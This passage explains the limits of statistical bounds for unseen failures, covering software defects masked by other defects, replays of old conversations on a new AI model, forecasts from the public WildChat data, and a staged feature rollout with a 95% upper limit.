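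Repairs can change use too. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops 30% of beta testers, and the developers fix it before release. Those users can now reach pages they could not open before, where all of them may encounter another crash. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their bound automatically covers defects hidden behind other defects, because no more users can reach the hidden defect than reach the one in front of it. But the sign-in crash appeared many times in the test, so it adds nothing to a count of defects seen once. The bound describes the software before the repair, so the developers need new reports on the repaired version.

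Replaying conversations with a new model shows how it answers old requests. If the model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will make requests that are missing from the sample. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to such a jump in capabilities. Their main sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. Because each replay stops after one reply, it doesn't show how users react to the new model, although early experiments with longer replays brought no meaningful improvement.

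Gradual change seems to make the forecasts less inaccurate than sudden change does. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations. Outside assessors can therefore make rough forecasts without a company's private data, at least for kinds of misbehaviour already on the list.

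For a new feature, the only direct evidence comes from people using it. The developer could first offer the booking tool to a small group and audit those conversations separately. If 1,000 conversations contained no new kind of failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such failures would be 0.3% of bookings, or 0.015% of all conversations if bookings make up 5%. That limit would hold for the wider release only if later customers used the tool the same way as the first group.
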